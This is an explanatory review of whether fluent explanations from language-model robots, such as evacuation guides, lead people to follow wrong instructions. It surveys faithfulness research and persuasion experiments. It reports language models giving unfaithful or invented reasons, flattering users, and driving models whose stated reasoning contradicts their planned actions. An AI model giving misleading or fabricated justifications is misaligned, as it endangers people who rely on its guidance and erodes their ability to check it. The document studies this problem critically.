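# Whether fluent explanations from language-model robots make people follow wrong guidance

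## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Roboticists have long proposed robots as emergency guides that lead people to an exit, stand in for signs or regulate the flow of a crowd. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a paper on how robots should behave during evacuations, lists these roles and the risk that people will trust a malfunctioning robot too much and follow it into danger. Such robots can now also talk. A robot that uses a large language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce new text) can give a reason for any instruction, including a wrong one.

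Suppose a fire alarm sounds in an office building. A visitor leaves a meeting room and sees a lit exit sign over the stairwell door. A robot in the corridor points the other way and says that smoke has filled the stairwell and that the loading bay is the safe way out. In fact, the stairwell is clear and the fire is in the loading bay. Does this explanation make the visitor more likely to walk towards the fire than if the robot had only pointed?

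People sometimes follow robots when they should not, and they sometimes follow AI advice more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the advice is correct. These two findings do not establish that a robot giving fluent explanations leads people to follow wrong guidance more often than a robot or an explanation does alone, though it might. Checking this requires defining the terms carefully.

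### Explanation, trust and following

Here, an explanation is any reason given with a piece of advice. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, cites a definition of an explanation as the answer to a "why" question, and the sentence about smoke answers one. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines explainability more narrowly, as a robot's ability to communicate the reasons behind its decisions, so a made-up reason would presumably not count. That is a sensible goal for a designer, but it is less useful for studying listeners, because the visitor in the corridor cannot check whether the reason she heard is the real one.

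A faithful explanation reports what produced the advice. A post-hoc explanation is given after the answer, to support it. A placebic explanation is phrased as a reason but adds no relevant information ("go this way, because this is the way to go"). A fluent explanation is worded in a way that is grammatical, coherent and easy to understand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that shaped the model's output.

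A faithful explanation can still be false. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give a wrong answer and accurately describe how it got there. The robot's sentence about smoke is false but faithful if its camera mistook steam for smoke and its route planner avoided the stairwell for that reason. The visitor would hear the same words, but they would be unfaithful as well as false, if the planner avoided the stairwell because of an outdated map and the language model filled in smoke because smoke usually goes with fire.

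For the people being guided, the most important distinction is between attitude and action. *Trust in automation*, a much older review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It treats reliance as a behaviour that also depends on other things. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Following is also a behaviour, and means doing what the advice says. A visitor may follow a robot she hardly trusts because she has no better idea. Another may ignore the robot and walk straight to the exit sign, then give the robot high marks on a questionnaire.

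Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and overreliance is following wrong advice. Lee and See's opening cases include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. The crew relied on the system without any persuasive explanation from it. For the evacuation question, overreliance is the outcome to count, because the visitor reaches the loading bay by following the wrong guidance, however much trust she reports on a questionnaire.

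### How a language-model robot produces a reason

A language-model robot speaks words that a large language model generates during the interaction, whereas a scripted robot speaks words that experimenters wrote beforehand. Several research groups use the humanoid robot Pepper, usually with a chain of programs. Speech recognition turns the person's words into text. The language model then generates a reply using that text, standing instructions and usually the earlier conversation. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound.

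Robots can also gesture as they speak. In the system behind *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026), the robot Pepper moved its body whenever it spoke and otherwise stood still, so its movement did not depend on whether what it said was true. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), the language model triggered gestures by calling functions in the robot's control software.

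The chain is slow. Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen (2026), in *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot*, cite response times between 3.84 and 8.96 seconds for recent systems, compared with the one or two seconds that people accept in conversation. Their own software replaces the chain with a speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces sound directly and fits its intonation to the content. Developers have less control over exact phrasing as a result. Pepper also lacks echo cancellation, so the software mutes the microphone while the robot talks, and anyone who wants to interrupt has to tap the screen. The robot would not pick up a visitor's shouted objection, halfway through the sentence about smoke, that the sign points to the stairs.

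None of these steps guarantees that the spoken reason matches whatever made the robot point. *HiBRIDGE* (2026), for example, describes a robot for group conversations in which one set of models determines whether the robot speaks, to whom, and with what kind of remark. A language model then writes the sentence from the kind of remark, the addressee and a list of the current speakers. It does not receive the evidence behind the choice. If a guide robot worked the same way, with a planner that picked the corridor and a language model that received only the direction, any reason the robot gave would be a guess.

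Cameras narrow this gap but don't close it. In *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026), Pepper took a picture every four seconds, and the language model received the newest one along with the person's words. In the software by Studerus and colleagues, the camera takes a picture only when the user or the model requests one, or when something such as an obstacle triggers it. In either setup, the model could still produce a confident sentence about a stairwell that the camera had never faced.

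Vision-language-action models combine seeing, reasoning in words and moving in a single model, but their movements do not always match their words. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give the example of a robot that planned in writing to pick up the soup but took the cream cheese. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, measured the mismatch in driving models on about 20,000 scenes from German roads. For a model they had trained for accurate paths, the planned path fitted the stated justification in 59.1% of cases. Training aimed specifically at consistency raised that to 71.1%. In one test scene with an artificially inserted cyclist, the path-trained model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

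Another AI model judged consistency, although it agreed with a human majority on most of the cases the researchers checked. A bigger caveat is that a path can fit a justification that played no part in producing it. Consistency is therefore a weaker property than faithfulness, and 71.1% is best read as an upper bound on faithfulness.

Researchers disagree about how often the reasons language models give for their answers are unfaithful. In an opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues offer three grounds for doubt. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may change the answer. And models sometimes flatter their users or invent facts, which produces coherent reasons for wrong outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports data that point towards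 a more favourable view. The study collected answers and explanations from 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. Seeing it removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, so the explanations carried information about how the models decide. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

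Part of the disagreement is about how to test whether reasoning is faithful. In a common test, the question includes a hint, for instance that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the professor in its written reasoning, many researchers call the reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can leave out the hint and still be faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. These points leave intact the modest claim that a robot's stated reason need not reflect what its sensors or planner did, and that the listener usually has no way to tell.

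### Two measures

Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead more than no explanation at all. That is a prediction about people, and an experiment can test it. Give everyone a wrong instruction, let chance decide who also hears a reason, and count who follows:

$$\text{explanation effect} = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong, explained}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong, unexplained})$$

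The subtraction matters because some people would have walked towards the loading bay anyway, out of habit or because others were going there. Both groups include such people, so their effect cancels out on average.

The explanation effect covers wrong instructions only. A reason might also help people accept correct ones, so a second measure asks whether people can tell the two apart:

$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong})$$

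Discrimination is closely related to what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what a system can do. The difference is that discrimination concerns behaviour instead of trust.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a robot gives 100 people a right instruction and 100 people a wrong one, without giving reasons. It then does the same with new participants, but gives reasons.

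| Invented example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the right instruction | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Follow the wrong instruction | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |

The explanation effect is 10 points, but discrimination has not changed. A researcher who reported only discrimination would conclude that explanations did no harm, although ten more people had walked into the fire. Even if explanations had raised the number of people following right instructions to 90, improving discrimination to 30 points, the same ten extra people would have been in danger.

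Ten more people also took the correct route, and this benefit would be larger with a robot that is usually right. If one instruction in twenty is wrong, then over 1,000 instructions, adding explanations would lead 95 more people to go the right way and 5 more to go the wrong way. But following a wrong instruction can do more harm than ignoring a right one, because someone who ignores a right instruction may still get out by the marked exit, while someone who follows a wrong one into smoke may not get back. Studies should therefore report how often people follow right and wrong instructions, how often the robot errs, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

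### Two readings of "deepen"

The claim that explanations deepen overtrust in robots can mean two different things. On the plain reading, the explanation effect is above zero when a robot gives the advice. Two groups are enough to test that, both with a robot and one with reasons. On the comparative reading, the explanation effect is larger for a robot than for a screen:

$$\text{explanation effect}_{\text{robot}} - \text{explanation effect}_{\text{screen}} > 0$$

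This comparison requires four groups: a robot and a screen, each with and without reasons. Suppose, again with invented figures, that giving reasons raises the rate at which people follow wrong guidance from 50% to 60% with a robot and from 30% to 40% with a screen. The plain reading is then correct, but the comparative reading is not, because reasons add 10 percentage points in both cases. People still follow wrong guidance more often when it comes from the robot, with or without reasons.

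A fair comparison has to keep the words the same. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) comes close, using the same dialogue program on the robot Pepper and on an Echo Dot, a small loudspeaker. But the two devices had different synthetic voices, so any difference in results could come from the voice or the body.

Another difficulty is that nearly everyone may follow a robot before it gives any reason, as a 2016 evacuation experiment with a robot guide suggests. If 95% of a group already follow, reasons can raise the rate by 5 points at most, a limit researchers call a ceiling. Mayne and colleagues met the same problem when they measured prediction accuracy, and they divided each gain by the room left for improvement. Their correction can reverse a conclusion about following. If reasons raise following from 95% to 100% for a robot and from 50% to 65% for a screen, the screen has the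 larger raw effect, 15 points to 5, but the robot has the larger corrected effect, 1.0 to 0.3. The corrected figure is fragile, however. With 100 people in each group, the robot's score would fall from 1.0 to 0.8 if just one person who was given reasons did not follow. It is much better to run the experiment where about half of people follow without reasons.

### The five links

The worry about the robot in the corridor depends on five claims, and each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

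1. Explanations raise overreliance. If reasons mostly help people spot bad advice, the worry never starts.
2. Explanations in language-model prose do so. Much older research used highlighted words or lists of factors, which may work quite differently from a paragraph that reads like a colleague's advice.
3. They do so when people hear them. A listener cannot reread a sentence to look for the weak step, but a listener can also miss half of it.
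4. They do so when they come from a robot that is physically present, in the room with the person and not on a screen or in a simulation. Here the plain and comparative readings part: the plain one needs only some effect from a robot in the room, the comparative one a larger effect than a screen has.
5. They do so under danger and time pressure. Hurry could lead people to accept anything that sounds like a reason. It could also make the reason irrelevant, because a robot that takes nearly nine seconds to respond may still be silent when the visitor has already chosen a door.

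## Theories of why a stated reason would make people comply

Psychologists have several theories of why a reason makes people comply, and these lead to different predictions about the robot in the corridor. On one theory, people would be as likely to follow the robot if it said "because this is the way to go" as if it gave the sentence about smoke. On another, they would be less likely to follow it if it gave a bad reason than if it gave none.

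### Mindless acceptance

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, argued that people follow scripts for much of ordinary life, repeating familiar sequences without attending to the details. In the script for a small favour, someone asks, gives a reason and gets what they asked for. A listener following this script notices that a reason was given but not what it was.

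To test this, an experimenter sat in a university library in New York and waited for people to use the photocopier. Just before each person paid, the experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a placebic reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of the 120 people who agreed:

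| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but did not increase compliance with large ones. Langer and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to start thinking when agreeing takes effort or when a message has an unfamiliar structure.

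Later writers often leave out the results for large favours. In *Generalization and truth*, Liberman (2009) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who reported that people accepted almost any request that had the form of an explanation, although they refused 76% of the placebic requests for large favours. Liberman also points out that the request without a reason was shorter than the others, and that the placebic one was odd enough that people may have complied out of pity.

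The estimates are also very noisy. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that for small favours the placebic reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 14. But the theory depends on the effect differing between small and large favours. That difference is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19, so chance could easily have produced much of it.

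Replications have had mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, did not reproduce the result in variants of the photocopier experiment. People complied less when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they had evidently paid attention to the reason. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, found only one published direct replication. In it, placebic and real reasons had nearly equal effects (0.67 and 0.69 standard deviations), but the researchers had excluded 34 of the 163 participants. Looser replications produced effects between 0.15 and 0.43.

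Heino and colleagues also ran a trial in which they sent 280 Finnish vocational students daily text messages about wearing an activity monitor. For a random half of the students, the messages included a reason that began with "Because". The reason had no detectable effect on how long students wore the monitor. One possible explanation they give is that the effect needs face-to-face contact. If so, giving a reason could still increase compliance when a robot does it in person. Research on AI explanations still draws on the original idea. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites the photocopier study for the claim that people notice a missing explanation but may be satisfied by a placebic one.

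"Go to the loading bay" could count as a small request or a large one. The walk takes the visitor little effort, but a mistake could kill her. A safety instruction is also supposed to benefit the listener, whereas a favour benefits the person who asks. The photocopier study varied how long people would have to wait and never put anyone at risk, so it doesn't show whether people would treat this instruction as a small request or a large one.

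People may stop thinking about the reasons they are given because little seems to be at stake, or because they can't take in any more information. Danger should make them think more if the first explanation is right, and less if the second is. *Mindlessness and gaining compliance in Computer-Human Interaction* (Liang, Lee and Jang, 2013) tested small, medium and large requests with no reason, a placebic reason or a sufficient one, and its results fitted the first explanation. If that explanation holds in evacuations, a visitor who believes a fire is real would think about what a robot says, while one who assumes it is a drill might not. An obvious way to test this is to have an evacuation robot give placebic messages.

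Whether a visitor is paying attention may matter less than it seems when the reason is false but plausible. A visitor on autopilot accepts the sentence about smoke because it has the form of a reason, and an attentive one may accept it because smoke is a good reason to avoid a stairwell. There is weak evidence for this in the photocopier study. The experimenter was presumably not in a rush, since they then went back to the table and counted the other person's copies. Yet claiming to be in a rush raised agreement to large favours from 24% to 42%, even though people were supposedly thinking about those requests. The standard error of that gain is about 13 percentage points by Gelman's method.

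### Arguments and surface cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to persuasion. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) summarise them in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*. On the central route, people think the arguments through, which takes both motivation and ability. If they lack either, they take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is, how many arguments there are or whether other people agree.

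Fluency could well be such a cue. According to *Cultural fluency, mindlessness, and gullibility* (2023), people tend to treat ease of processing as information unless they have a reason to discount it.

A fire alarm gives the visitor plenty of motivation to think but very little time. A simple formula shows what this implies. It is an illustration and not part of the model. Let $e$ be the weight that careful thought has in the visitor's judgement, $A$ the strength of the argument as she sees it, and $C$ the strength of the surface cues:

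$$\text{persuasion} = eA + (1-e)C$$

Suppose $e$ is 0.8 in a calm office and 0.2 during an alarm. More fluent wording that raises the surface cues by 10 points adds 2 points to persuasion in the office and 8 during the alarm. Raising the strength of the argument by 10 points adds 8 points in the office and 2 during the alarm. Time pressure therefore increases the effect of fluency and reduces the effect of argument strength.

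Some psychologists do not accept the division into two routes. A rival theory, the Unimodel, treats arguments and cues as the same kind of evidence, which people use as far as their motivation and ability allow. On this view, a hurried visitor should use whatever is easiest to take in, which could be a short argument such as "Smoke in the stairs". If a short, strong argument still persuades people under time pressure but a long one becomes less persuasive, the Unimodel explains this better than the two-route theories do.

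Time to think would not necessarily protect the visitor either. $A$ is the strength of the argument as she judges it, and a false claim about smoke behind a closed door may seem like a very strong argument. Careful thought helps her only if she can check the claim against something, which is why some researchers argue that explanations help when they make checking easy.

The effect of an explanation's length is harder to predict. If people use the number of arguments as a cue, a robot that lists four reasons should persuade a hurried visitor more than a robot that gives one. But this may not hold for speech, because a listener has to wait for the robot to finish, while a reader can see at a glance that a text is long.

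Very little of this comes from experiments with robots. *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) cites a 2022 review of robot persuasion in which only one of 54 studies even partly addressed structured argument. Most of the others tested surface cues. University of Toronto Engineering describes an exploratory study in which Shane Saunderson, then a doctoral student there, compared several persuasive strategies. It reports that an emotional appeal and a logical one influenced people most.

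### Robots as social actors

A third theory is that computers can trigger automatic social responses when they display social cues such as language, emotion or a role. Vonschallen and colleagues trace this idea to B. J. Fogg's persuasive technology framework. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) reports evidence that people mindlessly attribute human qualities to computers, with implications for how credible they find the information on a website.

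If people respond to a talking robot as they would to a person, giving a reason makes its instruction more considerate and a refusal more awkward, whatever the reason says, or nearly so. Physical presence should matter a good deal, because a body adds cues that a screen lacks, and a voice may add cues too. If this account is right, people who feel more obliged to a machine or like it more should comply with it more, but Liang and colleagues found that neither obligation nor liking correlated with compliance.

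Authority is another possible social reason to comply. People often obey someone in charge without asking why, but they seem less willing to accept a robot in that role. In *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), either a human or a robot ran an experiment and gave the commands, and participants obeyed the robot less.

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, distinguished two kinds of authority. They varied formal authority, which comes from a role such as boss or teacher, by presenting the robot as a peer or as an authority figure. They varied real authority by giving the robot control over monetary rewards and penalties. They concluded that a persuasive robot should act as a peer and offer positive incentives. The authoritative robot still had influence, though, and most people in that condition were changing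 their answers to fit its hints by the end, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes the research on robot authority as mixed. In one experiment it cites, people complied more with a robot that they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, people who worked with a human and a robot deferred more to whichever had authority.

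Saunderson and Nejat's finding that robots are more persuasive when they act like peers involved quiz answers and small payments. It may not carry over to a fire, where people may well want someone to take charge. A fire warden can shout "not that way" without giving a reason, whereas a robot that explains itself behaves more like a peer. If the finding does carry over, explaining could make the robot more persuasive, even if the explanation is wrong.

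### What the robot knows

All of these theories are about the listener. The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, which Vonschallen and colleagues propose for agents that generate their own words, also covers the speaker. Researchers can choose a scripted robot's words, but with a language-model robot they can only choose the knowledge they give it, for instance through its standing instructions, and then observe what it says.

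The model has three stages. The first is the agent's knowledge of itself (its role and personality), the user and the context, including the topic and the physical surroundings. This knowledge shapes the agent's persuasive behaviour, both what it says and how it delivers it. That behaviour shapes the user's attitudes to the message and to the agent, which together determine whether the user changes her mind or does what the agent recommends. The model also includes circumstances surrounding these stages, such as the agent's body, the difficulty of the task and the presence of other people.

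In a preliminary test, 113 people chatted online with an agent running on the language model GPT-4 about decisions on fitness, nutrition and investment. The researchers varied what the agent knew and measured how much people shifted resources toward what it recommended. Knowledge of the user and of the context made the agent more persuasive. Personality instructions had no significant effect, though Vonschallen and colleagues say the study may have been too small to detect one. Without knowledge of the context, the agent sometimes made up its recommendations.

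This suggests that a robot with no information about the building may give wrong guidance but have trouble persuading anyone to follow it. A robot with a floor plan but no smoke detector could be more dangerous, because it could correctly name the stairwell, the corridor and the loading bay, and those details would make its one invented claim more believable. The experiment did not test this. It used text and put nobody in danger, and it left out the model's middle stage because researchers do not yet have reliable ways to measure persuasive behaviour.

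The model is also hard to refute because it includes embodiment and message length among its factors but does not specify how much, or in which direction, they change the effect of a false reason.

### Raised expectations

Fluent reasons can also backfire, according to one theory. People infer competence from fluent speech, so they expect more of a robot that talks well. Because they judge it against that expectation, they lose more trust in it after a mistake that they would forgive in a machine that only beeps.

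A reason also gives the listener something to check. If the robot only points, the visitor cannot tell what it has got wrong. If it says that smoke has filled the stairwell, she can look through the window in the stairwell door. Let $d$ be the share of people who notice that the reason is false. Suppose that the reason raises following by $g$ points among those who do not notice and lowers it by $l$ points among those who do:

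$$\text{explanation effect} = (1-d)\,g - d\,l$$

Giving a reason lowers compliance overall when the share of people who see through it, $d$, exceeds $g/(g+l)$, where $g$ is the gain in compliance among people who don't see through it and $l$ is the loss among those who do. With a hypothetical gain of 15 points and loss of 45, the reason would backfire once more than a quarter of people saw through it. Under this theory, a plausible false reason could therefore work very well if people can see nothing that contradicts it.

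Direct evidence is scarce. González-Oliveras and colleagues cite work on persuasive backfiring, in which too much assertiveness undermines trust in a robot. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) uses data from an experiment that could test whether explanations raise expectations. A robot gave people recommendations about a series of buildings. The buildings and the robot's performance were the same for everyone, but depending on the group, the robot gave no explanation, explained its decisions, or explained both its decisions and its learning. The researchers recorded whether people complied just after its first mistake. If explanations raise expectations, compliance should fall most in the groups that heard them.

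### Where the predictions differ

The table applies each theory to a false but plausible reason. The entries for time pressure and physical presence are inferences from each theory's premises, not experimental results.

| Theory | More fluent wording | Longer reason | Time pressure | Physical presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless acceptance | No change, if it already sounds like a reason | No change | Larger effect if overload causes mindlessness, smaller if low stakes do | No clear prediction |
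| Elaboration likelihood model | Larger effect, above all in a hurry | Larger effect in a hurry, if people hear it out | Fluency counts for more, content for less | Larger effect if the body works as a surface cue |
| Social response | Larger effect, as the robot seems more like a person | No clear prediction | Larger effect, because social responses are automatic | Larger effect |
| Knowledge-based Persuasion Model | Larger effect if people think better of the message or robot | Matters, direction open | Part of the context, direction open | Matters, direction open |
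| Raised expectations | Larger effect until an error shows, then a larger loss | More claims that could prove false | Larger effect, because fewer people notice errors | Larger loss after an error, if a body also raises expectations |

Comparing a placebic reason with a plausible false one would separate the first two theories. If listeners respond only to the form of a reason, both reasons should work equally well. If they weigh the argument, the plausible reason should work better, but its advantage should shrink when they have to hurry. To test the theory of raised expectations, the robot has to make a mistake that people can see, such as leading them to the wrong meeting room before the alarm goes off. If fluent explanations raise expectations, fewer people should then follow a robot that gave a fluent reason for going the wrong way than one that said nothing.

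## Screen experiments with AI explanations before language models

Before language models could write fluent reasons, researchers hoped that simpler explanations would help people catch an AI system's mistakes, because people would notice a bad reason and look more closely at the advice. In the on-screen experiments, the explanations were usually highlighted words or lists of the factors that had most influenced the advice.

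In early studies, people often made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51.1% accurate on their own and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Even a meaningless explanation would have improved people's scores if it made them agree with this AI more often.

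### Advice from an equally accurate AI

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing material on which the AI did about as well as people. In two tasks, one using beer reviews and the other book reviews, people decided whether each review was positive or negative. The AI judged 84% of the 50 reviews in each set correctly, and people without AI help got 85% to 87% right in a pilot. The third task used 20 logic questions like those in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. The AI got 65% of these right and people got 67%.

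The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers, of whom about 100 per condition passed the screening and finished. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. The rest also saw one of several versions of an explanation. The simplest gave reasons only for the recommended answer. Another also gave reasons for the AI's second choice, and an adaptive version did so only when the AI's confidence was low.

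For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted phrases that either software or a researcher had picked out. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote arguments of one or two sentences, including some for wrong answers. The arguments for wrong answers resemble the robot's sentence about smoke, because each was a competent writer's attempt at a short, convincing case for something false.

People who had the AI's advice were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews they reached 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 88% with the simplest explanations. But the simplest explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right, and on beer reviews and LSAT questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people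 more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and people found most of the AI's mistakes on books easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging books reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions. A visitor in a burning building is unlikely to have had this practice with the robot.

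The comparison of right and wrong advice was a follow-up analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, although a pilot on beer reviews had shown the same pattern. It also measures what an explanation adds to a confidence score, and an explanation might add more to a bare instruction, such as a robot pointing down a corridor. The LSAT result is harder to interpret than the beer result. The beer task had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly after wrong advice had followed it, but the LSAT questions had four, so people could have chosen a different wrong answer.

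### Empty and random explanations

If explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right, their content may hardly matter. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea of the photocopier study to software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, using a mock-up nutrition app that recommended a salad for lunch.

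None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten who saw placebic explanations chose it. These explanations said, for instance, that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Four of the ten who saw real explanations, which mentioned calories and the app's certainty, also chose the salad. Both groups that saw explanations gave higher trust ratings on nearly every question than the group that saw none.

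With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of four to zero about 9% of the time. The placebic text also promised that the recommendation would give the best result, and the four people who followed it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise rather than to the empty reason. The task also had no correct choice, because the mother wanted both to lose weight and to avoid salad, so the study could measure whether people followed the recommendation but not whether they relied on it too much.

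*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) cites a study with a more direct result, in which explanations made people follow an AI significantly more often even if the explanations' content was random. In the paper's own pilot, 121 people decided on 12 loan applications with an AI that was wrong about four of them. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw which factors mattered most, and some saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each choice. The group that saw predicted profits and losses tended to follow the AI most, especially when it was wrong, so they were worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Like the robot's sentence about smoke, these explanations described what would happen if people ignored the advice.

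Other studies suggest that people do pay attention to content. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found in an image-classification experiment that people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports that neither real explanations nor ones written for a different case changed accuracy.

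Trust ratings poorly predict what people will do. Every type of explanation tested in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) raised reported trust. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) gave people plausible but baseless explanations of an AI's guesses about the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI even though they reported trusting it more.

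### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh, often without realising it, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, only 2% of participants answering LSAT questions reported using the explanations to check the AI.

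To vary this effort, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because solving the maze was slow but tracing the highlighted path was still fairly quick.

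Writing the path out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed wrong advice, although only 15 people saw this version. People also followed wrong advice less often when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

A simplified version of this reasoning fits in one line. Let $q$ be how likely the person thinks it is that the advice is wrong, $v$ the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, $L$ the loss from following wrong advice and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

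$$q\,v\,L > c$$

If a participant thinks the AI is wrong one time in five, and a check always reveals the right exit, then they can expect checking to earn them an average of 10 cents more at the higher rate of pay but only 0.2 cents more at the lower one, which gives them much less reason to make the effort.

An explanation that highlights the path lowers $c$, so more people check the advice, but one that makes the adviser seem competent lowers $q$, so fewer people do. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of $c$, so they avoided giving the AI humanlike features, which earlier research had linked to greater trust, and emphasised that people could reject its suggestions. A guide robot with a face and a confident voice might lower $q$ much more than their maze program did.

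### Explanations that allow verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a more general claim, which is that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Their argument has four premises:

1. A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if the person can tell which advice to accept.
2. For a single decision, an explanation helps with this only if it makes the answer easier to check.
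3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer. This rarely settles whether the answer is right, because an AI can make a mistake for a believable reason or get the right answer for a bad one.
4. Many tasks, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime, allow no easy check with any explanation.

If these premises are correct, explanations should rarely help. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier research. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI did better together than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three are ambiguous because people and AI also did better together without explanations. The pattern fits the prediction, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations already knowing the results, which may have influenced their choices.

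On this view, whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters little for a single decision. A made-up explanation that lets someone check the answer is more useful than a faithful one that doesn't.

The argument works best for a maze, because someone can check a highlighted path by following it, without searching the whole maze. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, although another route to the same exit might exist. Finding the nearest of three exits is harder. Fok and Weld predict that showing the path to one exit would not help, but showing the shortest path to each would. The robot's claim that the loading bay is the safe way out is hard to judge for the same reason, because it requires comparing two routes.

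When an AI reads a lung scan, its explanation can expose a mistake more easily than it can confirm an answer. If the AI diagnoses cancer but highlights something outside the lung, a doctor should be concerned, though the diagnosis might still be right. If it highlights a shadow inside the lung, the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow is cancer, which was the original question. A patient probably could not make that judgment, because verifying an answer takes knowledge of the subject.

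The robot's claim that smoke blocks the exit is specific, but the evidence is behind a door. The visitor could walk over and look, but anyone who thinks a stairwell may be full of smoke has good reason to keep the door shut. A highlighted path makes checking easier, while the robot's claim discourages it. Even if she looked and found the stairwell clear, she would not learn that the fire was in the loading bay.

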